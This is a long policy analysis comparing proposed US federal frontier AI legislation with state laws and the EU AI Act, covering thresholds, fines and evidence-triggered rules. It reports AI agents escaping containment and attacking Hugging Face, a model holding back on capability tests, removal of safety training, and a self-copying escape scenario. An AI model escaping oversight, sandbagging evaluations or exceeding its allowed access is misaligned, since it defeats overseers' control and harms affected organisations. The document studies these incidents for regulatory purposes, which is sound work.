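Fiefia told the same panel that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted. He accepts that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and wants states to keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. This is close to the division in section 9, although his own Utah bill also covered catastrophic risk. His position makes sense if state frontier laws substitute for federal action, because a good federal law would then remove much of the need for them.

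He also called states "laboratories of democracy" that can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. Congress can learn most when states try different things, but New York and Illinois copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, including its gaps. Illinois is trying something different with its audits, though a federal ceiling could end that experiment before the first audit in 2028. Trahan's floor would let it continue if Illinois's rule counted as more protective.

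Fiefia objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". That objection applies more strongly to section 9, which never expires. But states can also be slow. California's legislature didn't close the gap in SB 53 in the weeks after OpenAI itself asked for a stricter law.

Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, suggested that Congress should match the strongest state protections and leave ordinary conflict preemption to settle direct contradictions between state and federal law. If the federal law were strong enough, few states would have much reason to go further, and companies would get something close to a single standard, though they would have to follow the strictest rules everywhere.

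### The Congress that sits in January 2027

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. With these majorities, Democratic leaders can bring Trahan's version to a vote without Obernolte, but they can't make it law alone. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. If Trump vetoed it, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted.

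Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to Saxena. His support still matters in the new Congress because it could bring other Republicans with it. They may find a federal floor hard to accept, since companies would have to follow both the federal law and any stricter state law. Democrats have less reason to accept a federal ceiling than they had in July, because state laws remain in force if negotiations fail. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on 1 January, days before the new Congress meets.

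More states may follow them. Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in five states, including Texas and Ohio. Fiefia, whose bill died in the Utah Senate, will join that chamber and plans to reintroduce it. Neither he nor Butler expects Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expects some federal movement but questions how comprehensive it will be.

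## Developers, models and activities that the rules miss

If Congress again passes no comprehensive AI law, American frontier developers will be subject to three state laws and, when they sell in Europe, to the EU's AI Act. The rules in those laws and in the FRONTIER Act depend first on how much computing power a company used to train its model. The American rules also depend on the company's revenue, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

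### Which companies fall under which law

| Law or bill | Training compute | Revenue and spending | Duties that start here |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ operations | No minimum | Documentation, copyright policy, training-data summary |
| EU Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ | No minimum | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| California, New York and Illinois, frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ | No minimum | Basic transparency reports, incident reports |
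| The same states, large developer | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Published framework, risk summaries, and audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | Above 10²⁶ | No minimum | Transparency reports, incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, large developer | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending, over 36 months | Published framework, yearly audit, registration |
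| FRONTIER Act, very large developer | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending, over 36 months | Licensed verifier |

The FRONTIER Act's middle tier could include companies that the states treat as small, because its revenue minimum of $50 million over 36 months averages less than $17 million a year. The June draft applied a $50 million minimum to every frontier developer, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill applies it only to the upper tiers, so a company with no revenue can now fall into the lowest tier.

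The laws would treat five invented companies very differently.

| Invented company | EU Act | Three state laws | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory: 5 × 10²⁶ operations, $20 billion of revenue a year, $40 billion of AI spending in three years | Systemic-risk duties | Large developer | Very large developer |
| Start-up: 3 × 10²⁶ operations, $5 million a year, $4 billion of AI spending in three years | Systemic-risk duties if it sells in Europe | Lightest duties | Lightest duties |
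| Chinese developer of downloadable models: 6 × 10²⁵ operations, $2 billion a year | Systemic-risk duties if it offers them in Europe | None | None |
| Fine-tuner: adds 10²⁴ operations to another company's model, which took 2 × 10²⁶ | Probably no systemic-risk duties | Probably none | Unclear |
| Secretive laboratory: 4 × 10²⁶ operations, $800 million a year from other products, $3 billion of AI spending in three years, never releases its model | Probably none | Large developer, but no transparency reports | Large developer, but no transparency reports |

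The start-up's model used more than half as much computing power as the leading laboratory's, yet no American law or bill in the table would make the start-up write a safety plan. It would have to report incidents, but the penalty clause in the New York State Senate's text mentions only large developers, as does California's. New York originally used computing power to decide which developers were large, then switched to revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

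California's legislators knew about this gap. They wrote in SB 53's opening findings (AGORA's copy) that smaller companies' models might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state might then need another law. Anthropic has suggested a simple remedy in the policy framework behind its draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework's rules would apply to developers of very large models with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. The start-up spends about $1.3 billion a year, so it would probably be covered.

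Jay Obernolte wants to focus oversight on the largest developers so that regulation doesn't undermine innovation, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Protecting innovation is a good reason to exempt a company with ten employees, but a weaker reason to exempt one that can spend $4 billion and could easily afford to write a plan.

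It is harder to say whether the rules cover the fine-tuner. The American laws count the computing power used for the original training run as well as for any later changes, so the fine-tuner's modified model is above 10²⁶ operations. But California and New York count a company as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power, and the fine-tuner did only about one two-hundredth of the training. The FRONTIER Act's definition lacks those words, so a court could rule either way. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists companies that fall outside New York's law, such as those that only host a model or build applications on it, but doesn't mention fine-tuning. In Europe, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company as the developer of a modified model only if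 it used more than a third of the original model's computing power. Exempting fine-tuners is sensible when a hospital trains a model on its own records, but less so when a company removes the model's safeguards and sells the result.

### Why training compute is becoming a weaker guide

A developer can estimate training compute in advance by multiplying six by the number of weights the model uses for each token (a word or part of one) and by the number of tokens in its training data. A trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens give about 10²⁶ operations. This estimate is becoming a less reliable sign of what a model can do.

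One reason is that developers keep finding more efficient ways to train. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ two years later. Even at the slow end of their range, a halving every 14 months, it would take about 3 × 10²⁵. In both cases, the model would be above the EU's threshold for systemic risk and well below the American one. Their data end in 2023, so the present rate may differ.

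Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers, can save even more. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. DeepSeek reported that one of them, with 32 billion weights, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. DeepSeek built that model on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, which was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the formula gives roughly 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations. This is about a third of the EU threshold and less than a twenty-fifth of the American one. The American definitions count the original run and later fine-tuning, but don't mention the computing power used to train the model that supplied the answers.

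None of the thresholds counts the computing power used to run a model, and increasing it is another way for developers to improve results. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that its o1 model solved more competition mathematics problems when it had longer to work on them. A company can also run many copies at once, as OpenAI did with the roughly 1,200 agents in its July test.

A compute threshold is still useful because it identifies today's leading developers, and a company knows before it starts training whether it will cross the line. If the law depended on dangerous capabilities, every small developer might have to pay for tests to prove that it was exempt. Models below the threshold also tend to trail the best ones, which gives defenders some time to prepare. But as computing gets cheaper, the threshold will also start to catch companies whose models are no longer near the frontier. The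 FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold to exempt those companies, but not lower it to cover models that now fall below it.

### Training and internal use

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and in September another agent escaped during training. The state laws require large developers to explain how they decide whether to release a frontier model or use it extensively inside the company, but not how they decide whether to start or continue a training run. The closest duty is to provide a confidential summary of risks from internal use. That summary is normally due every three months, while the agents in July took only three days to get from the open internet into Hugging Face's systems. Developers can follow a different schedule, but New York, unlike California, must agree to it.

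The U.S. House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act would do more about internal use in some ways, because verifiers would have to assess it and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it. But the state laws require frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight, and the bill does not. If section 9 of the bill displaced the state laws, that requirement would disappear unless the Under Secretary restored it by regulation. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, has pushed to add language on containing AI systems (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

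The definitions could also leave a gap during training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations. If an agent escaped a third of the way through a run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the developer could argue that the model wasn't yet a frontier model, so it had nothing to report. A judge might well reject that argument, but Congress could easily rule it out.

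Some people would leave most research unregulated because developers learn what is dangerous by running experiments. If a company needed paperwork for every risky test, it might run fewer of them and discover dangers only after release. The EU's exemption for some research before release reflects a similar concern. This is a strong reason not to require approval for each experiment, but it does little to justify exempting companies from isolating their tests properly and reporting escapes.

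### AI systems that do AI research

A laboratory could hand most of its research to AI systems without telling anyone. The state laws count a risk as catastrophic only if it involves weapons, serious crime without human oversight, or a model that evades control, so faster AI research doesn't qualify. A developer might discuss faster research in its framework as a possible cause of losing control, but the laws don't require the developer to publish how much of its research is automated.

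Lori Trahan's proposed disclosure and audit duties would apply when AI systems help to build new models "with little human involvement", in the words of Lau and colleagues. Without the full text, it isn't clear how little involvement would trigger the duties. If AI writes 90% of a laboratory's code but people choose every experiment, the work would count as almost fully automated under a rule about code but not under a rule about decisions.

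A milder bill avoids part of this problem by measuring something that companies can record. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* describes the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Representatives George Whitesides (D-California) and Pat Harrigan (R-North Carolina) introduced in August. CAISI, the federal testing body, could ask developers to estimate how much work their AI systems complete without human review. Its tests before a model's release would also have to measure how well the model can do AI research by itself. But Harrigan's office emphasised that the bill would create no new mandates for companies, so the laboratory with the most to hide could refuse to take part.

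Opponents of a rule here can argue that automated research is simply a productive way to work, and that regulators can judge the resulting model when it comes out. That assumes the developer releases the model, which the secretive laboratory in the table never does. Regulators might also fall behind if a company built several generations of models in the six months between a verifier's reports. Another objection is that publishing details could show rivals which methods succeed, but confidential reports would deal with that. Ziosi and colleagues list full automation of AI research among the problems California still needs to address.

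### Downloadable models after release

A developer that publishes a model's weights must publish a transparency report if the model is above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would also treat releasing the weights of an existing model as a substantial modification, which requires a new report. Once the weights are public, the developer loses most of its ability to comply with the rules. For example, it must report critical safety incidents involving its models, but it can't see what happens when other people run them on their own computers.

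Safeguards don't last long after a model is released either. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. A criminal who did this would use far too little computing power to count as a frontier developer.

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cover some modified copies, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. The developer would have to take down its own copy. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the model could apparently keep using it. A cloud company could apparently also keep hosting it for thousands of customers, even though it might be the only business able to switch off many copies at once.

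Narayanan and Kapoor worry about many products sharing the same flaws, which is one reason to leave downloadable models unrestricted. Researchers can also examine a downloadable model without the developer's permission, and businesses can run it without sending private data to another company. An American restriction would do little about models that people can download from China. These benefits are greatest for models well behind the frontier. The strongest argument for restricting the most capable models is that a developer can never recall a model once people have downloaded it, whereas it can fix a mistake in a closed model the next day.

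### Government and military use

California, New York and the FRONTIER Act all exclude the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. If the army used a model to choose targets, the model's developer wouldn't have to assess the danger of a lawful strike going wrong. The Secretary of Commerce also couldn't cite that danger to stop the army's use of the model under the emergency power. Unlawful activity isn't excluded, but much of the evidence that an activity was unlawful could be classified.

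The exclusion covers only the federal government, so a developer would still have to consider risks from state police or a foreign army. New York goes further by defining a developer as a person or nongovernmental organisation, which leaves out any public agency that trains its own model. It also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. The EU Act doesn't apply to AI systems that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

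Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that supplied a model confidentially for national security could delay its public report until it released the model more widely. But it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary immediately, so at least one civilian official would know what the model could do.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the military outside a civilian statute. Commanders and elected officials already answer for military decisions, and a state attorney general is badly placed to second-guess a secret operation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires senior officials to review many of them before development and again before use. But the Pentagon can rewrite that directive, and it doesn't apply to civilian intelligence agencies.

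### Harms that add up

Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents leading laboratories recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The statutes count only damage from a "single incident", so they could miss large losses made up of many small ones. For example, if criminals used one model to cheat 300,000 people out of $5,000 each, the victims would lose $1.5 billion in total.

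California law, New York law and the FRONTIER Act don't define "single incident". A court might treat an automated fraud campaign as one incident, or treat the harm to each victim as a separate one. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June draft's definition of catastrophic risk didn't require a single incident, so the question didn't arise. The July bill restored that requirement. Like New York's law, it also excludes falls in the value of shares, so a model that caused a stock-market crash might not reach the $1 billion threshold even if investors lost far more.

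EU law comes closest to covering gradual harm, since its definition of systemic risk includes harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights and sets no minimum amount of damage. In the United States, victims must mostly rely on fraud and consumer protection law.

General law may work better here. Steven Shavell's conditions favour lawsuits when the injurer can pay, and a large developer could pay for many losses of $5,000. If frontier regulators also had to investigate every scam, they would have less time for the disasters that courts can't put right. But victims also need to know whom to sue, and most fraud victims never find out which model the criminal used. Regulators could ask developers for yearly totals of the misuse they detect, which would reveal a pattern without making each scam a reportable incident.

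### Incidents that cross borders

If an AI agent being tested in California broke into another country's health-insurance portal and copied a million patients' records, but nobody was hurt, California and New York probably wouldn't require a report. The FRONTIER Act probably would, because the developer had lost control of the model, but the report would go to an American official who must restrict it to staff who need to know. The bill doesn't require anyone to warn the foreign government or the patients.

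Even when California receives a report, SB 53 mentions sharing it only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which could include foreign ones. The foreign country could open its own criminal investigation, but its police would need American help to get the agent's logs, which would be in California.

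Responsibility was similarly divided in July, when American models acted against real people and organisations while Britain's AI Security Institute was testing them. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want a report when a model does serious harm within their borders.

Governments already warn each other about cyberattacks informally. Making this automatic would carry a security risk, because a full report could show a hostile government how to repeat the attack. A duty to tell the victim quickly what an agent had accessed would avoid most of that danger, because the victim needs to know what to repair, not how the model works.

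### Regulators' staff and the size of fines

Even a law without gaps needs people to enforce it. The EU's AI Office had only 40 people working on AI safety before August, though it is adding posts, and CAISI receives about $10 million a year. The June draft would have given CAISI the formal status it lacks and authorised $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Congress would still have had to provide the money separately.

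The FRONTIER Act sets no budget for its new Under Secretary, and the fees it would charge large developers would pay only for the register. New York's funding is more secure because large developers must pay all the costs of administering its law. The money will go to a department that supervises banks and insurers, so the new office will have to hire people who understand frontier models. California and Illinois send incident reports to emergency agencies that usually prepare for disasters such as floods.

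In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, or about $192 million a day. OpenAI hasn't confirmed the figure.

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Compared with revenue of $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Less than eight minutes of revenue |
| New York or Illinois, repeated violation | $3 million per violation | About 23 minutes of revenue |
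| FRONTIER Act, failure to register | $10,000 a day | 0.005% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, reporting and verification duties | $1 million a day per violation | About 0.5% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order | $10 million a day per violation | About 5% of daily revenue |
| EU Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | $2.1 billion, or about 11 days of revenue |

The EU would base its fine on the previous financial year's turnover, so the fine on a fast-growing company would probably be well below $2.1 billion. The American totals could be higher, since one episode may involve several violations. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

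Suppose the company could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a required assessment and releasing a model 30 days early. At $1 million a day, the fine would be $30 million, leaving the company $470 million ahead. The bill also lets the attorney general ask a court to order compliance, which would deter the company more if officials noticed the missing assessment in time.

Some people defend small penalties. Morrison Foerster reports that New York cut its maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. The change brought the law closer to California's. Lower fines give companies less reason to argue over whether an incident was reportable, and a regulator that depends on companies to report their own failures needs their cooperation. A fine based on revenue, like the EU's, could be low for a small developer and still matter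 to a large one.

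## Rules that tighten or loosen as evidence arrives

A fine set as a share of revenue grows with the company, so it stays up to date without an amendment to the law. Compute thresholds, incident definitions and safety tests don't adjust automatically. Legislators who expect AI to keep changing can let officials revise such details, or write duties that begin only when specified evidence appears.

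These designs respond to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, and their abilities can change from one release to the next, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments therefore face a version of the Collingridge dilemma, in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

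The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described two kinds of scheme that might help. Some add safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before a release. The difference matters most when there is little evidence either way, because the first kind then allows the release, while the second blocks it until the developer provides evidence of safety.

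### Collecting evidence first

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by experts whom Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047, recommends policies that generate evidence, such as disclosure and incident reporting. It argues that these policies cost little because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. Officials can then learn which risks are real before they choose more expensive rules. The report cites tobacco as a warning, since the suppression of independent research left consumers worse informed and led to costly litigation.

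Bommasani and colleagues don't claim that every other rule must wait for disclosure. They also count theory and simulation as evidence, since people can predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without seeing one explode. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) adds that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. For example, if officials refused to require incident reports until incidents proved common, they might never find out how common incidents were. Narayanan and Kapoor, whom the paper criticises, also support incident reporting, so the disagreement is about what governments should do after that.

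For incident reports, Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a narrow list of harms, so that reports are consistent, and expanding it as officials learn. They suggest that legislators consider letting an agency expand the list. California adopted a narrow list, which did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, but SB 53's yearly review does not include the definition of an incident. The legislature can still change that definition, and it has amended the state's data breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

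### Duties that begin with a test result

Under an if-then commitment, a developer must take measures it chose in advance if tests show that its model can do a certain dangerous thing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) points out that such a commitment settles who acts and how, without anyone having to predict when the ability will arrive.

Companies have acted on such commitments. Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed them. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the early-warning threshold for hacking ability, which meant a revised version might reach the critical level within months.

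However, similar ratings lead to very different duties. In the frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare, Meta stops developing a model it rates "critical", while OpenAI halts development until its safeguards meet a set standard. NVIDIA's top rating requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from a committee, such as its own ethics committee. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) objects that companies define the risks, choose the criteria and revise the commitments on their own. Anthropic made an if-then commitment to pause but later dropped it.

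SB 53 makes these commitments binding but lets developers choose the trigger. The FRONTIER Act does the same, subject to federal minimum requirements. The European Commission's *Article 51*, a clause of the AI Act, comes closest to a statutory trigger. Under it, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve, and a model that met it last year might fall below it without becoming any safer.

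### One rule worked through

Suppose Congress turned Google's critical level for hacking into law. A model reaches that level when it can cut the cost of a serious cyberattack tenfold. The rest of this rule, including its figures, is invented.

An evaluator tests for the capability by asking 40 professional hackers to break into copies of a hospital's network. A randomly chosen half also get the model with its safeguards turned off. The working time for a successful break-in costs $50,000 without the model and $8,000 with it, a reduction by a factor of 6.25.

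A factor of five triggers an alert, and the developer must then inform the regulator and repeat the test every three months. At a factor of ten, the developer may release the model only to organisations that defend computer systems. It may release the model more widely once the evaluator confirms that the safeguards keep the factor below ten for other users.

If the rule uses the best estimate, the model in the example sets off the alert but not the restriction, so the developer can release it. But with only 40 hackers, the true factor might be anywhere from 3 to 13. If the rule uses the top of that range, the restriction applies, which is roughly how Anthropic treated its doubts about Claude Opus 4. This would hold back some harmless models, but it would also give developers a reason to pay for larger trials, because a narrower range might fall below the threshold for restriction.

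The regulator assigns the evaluator, as in Gujarat's reformed audits, and certifies the result. The duty then applies at once, without a new law.

The test will go out of date, partly because hackers who don't have the new model will be using older ones. Suppose the older models cut the cost of a break-in from $50,000 to $10,000 and the new one cuts it to $2,000. The new model has lowered the cost by a factor of only five, even though an attack now costs a twenty-fifth of the original amount. Congress could prevent this by fixing the baseline at $50,000. Bommasani and colleagues recommend judging AI by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of earlier technologies, but this doesn't settle whether last year's AI models belong in the baseline.

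The rule could also make each test expire after a year and restrict new models until the regulator approves a replacement. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' July text of the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that runs the tests loses its licence if new technology makes its methods obsolete.

A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that this has become more common, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. If the model in the example held back during the test, a break-in might appear to cost $20,000, and the factor would be 2.5, too low even for an alert. The evaluator could disguise the test as ordinary work, or train the model briefly on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. If the results suggested the model was holding back, the rule would treat the model as having crossed the threshold.

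These checks can fail too, so the rule needs a trigger that doesn't depend on a test. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests using patterns of worrying behaviour in incident reports. If OpenAI had reported the 5 July takeover of its internal system, such a rule could have triggered new duties before the agents reached Hugging Face.

### Expiry dates and reviews

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, which makes some businesses tell customers when they are dealing with AI, was due to expire in May 2025. Early that year the legislature extended it to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. The deadline gave legislators a reason to reconsider the law within a year, though they could have amended it anyway.

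Temporary rules can also become permanent. Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

When a regulatory power has a time limit, much depends on whether it renews or lapses if nobody acts. Article 97 of the AI Act gives the Commission the power, for five years from August 2024, to change the compute threshold. That power then renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. By contrast, the June draft of the Great American AI Act limited federal powers over verifiers to three years, so opponents in the Senate could have ended that oversight by blocking a vote to renew it.

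A review date is milder, because the law stays in force whatever the reviewers conclude. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists what the department must consider in its yearly review of SB 53's definitions. The department should aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that companies can apply before they start training. These criteria favour definitions based on computing power and revenue over those based on dangerous abilities, which nobody can test until a model exists. The department sends its recommendations to the legislature and can't change the definitions itself.

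### Who can move a threshold, and in which direction

Over time, a fixed compute threshold can cover too many companies and still miss dangerous models. *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, presents SB 53's review as a guard against "scope creep", in which the law gradually covers more developers.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary for AI Security correct the excess coverage but not the gaps.

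| | FRONTIER Act, July text | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the threshold | The Under Secretary | The Commission | The legislature |
| Direction | Up only | Up or down | Up or down |
| What else they can change | Revenue and spending minimums, up only | Benchmarks and indicators of capability | Anything in the law |
| When they must consider a change | At least every two years | When technology makes it necessary | After each yearly report, if they choose |

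The bill requires the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk. If officials found such a risk in models trained with half the threshold amount, they would have to ask Congress for a new law. An official who raised the threshold and then discovered that the old one had been right apparently couldn't lower it again, so a careful official might hesitate to raise it at all. That would hurt the smaller companies that the power to raise it is meant to help.

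There is a reasonable argument for allowing regulation only to reduce the number of companies covered. Breaches can bring penalties of $1 million a day, and Congress may want to decide for itself which companies face them. The Under Secretary could still make the rules stricter for covered companies by updating the minimum standards for safety frameworks, which the bill requires officials to review every year.

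The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold, and can also designate individual models below it. Most of the pressure has been to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on local companies, and that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

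Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, notes that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although observers expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months. The European Commission's text of the Act still had the original figure on 27 July, six days before enforcement began.

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing threshold counts the computing power used to run a model, and changing a threshold's number wouldn't fix that. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want officials to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. The Commission can partly do this by adding benchmarks, but the FRONTIER Act's clause on thresholds gives the Under Secretary no such power.

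*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a threshold that moves by formula, like the rules that make banks hold more capital during a boom. Requirements would tighten when AI abilities were advancing quickly and relax when progress slowed. Companies would find it harder to time releases to stay just below the threshold. But one developer's duties could tighten because its rivals' models had improved, and people would dispute how to measure the pace of progress.

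### Leaving the details to agencies and codes

Legislators can also write a broad duty and leave the details to others, as the EU did with Article 55 and its Code of Practice. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, after publishing a draft and taking comments. Officials can revise details like these without amending the law itself.

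Regulators can also loosen a law this way. Under July's Digital Omnibus, the Commission has until August 2027 to identify cases in which some of the AI Act's duties need not apply to AI built into products such as medical devices. In those cases, other EU rules must already protect people at least as well, and the overall level of protection can't fall, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

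The weakness of this approach is that companies may have to comply before regulators settle the details. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and some national governments struggled to appoint enforcers, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. These problems contributed to the decision to postpone the high-risk rules. The FRONTIER Act could face similar delays because its new office would have to write several sets of rules at once.

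### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox lets a company try out a product under supervision while officials relax some of the rules. It is different from the computing sandbox that OpenAI's agents escaped. Under the AI Act, a company that follows its sandbox plan in good faith can't receive an administrative fine for breaking the Act, but it must still compensate anyone it harms. In the US Senate, Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let companies apply for two-year waivers from federal regulations. Companies could renew a waiver for up to ten years in total, by which point it would look much like a permanent exemption.

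A 2024 Utah law on AI lets companies negotiate temporary relief from state rules. One of the early agreements was with ElizaChat, which was developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The state's AI office also studied mental health chatbots more generally. In 2025 Utah passed a law that requires these chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' health information.

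This works when a trial has few users and officials can watch what happens to them. It is less suitable for frontier models because few rules restrict their developers and a dangerous model may harm people outside the trial.

### Certainty and speed

Investors may dislike any rule that officials can change, as they seem to have disliked the early uncertainty about the GDPR. A developer planning a data centre several years ahead faces similar uncertainty if a regulator can change the threshold. The FRONTIER Act would give companies at least 180 days' notice of a new threshold and apply it only to later obligations. Congress could also set limits in advance, such as barring officials from moving the threshold by more than a factor of ten in either direction.

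But rulemaking and notice take time. Suppose an agency spends nine months writing a rule to lower a compute threshold, then gives 180 days' notice. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated for earlier models, it will fall by almost three-quarters before the rule takes effect. An if-then rule avoids most of this delay because officials set the duty before the evidence arrives and companies can read the trigger in advance. But someone must still have thought of the right danger and built a test for it.

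Officials can prepare for some dangers without a test. *Capability-Based Planning* gives the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A government can ask today who would notice, which agency would take charge and what legal power it would have to stop the model. If the agency would have no such power, legislators know which law to write, even if nobody can say how likely the escape is.
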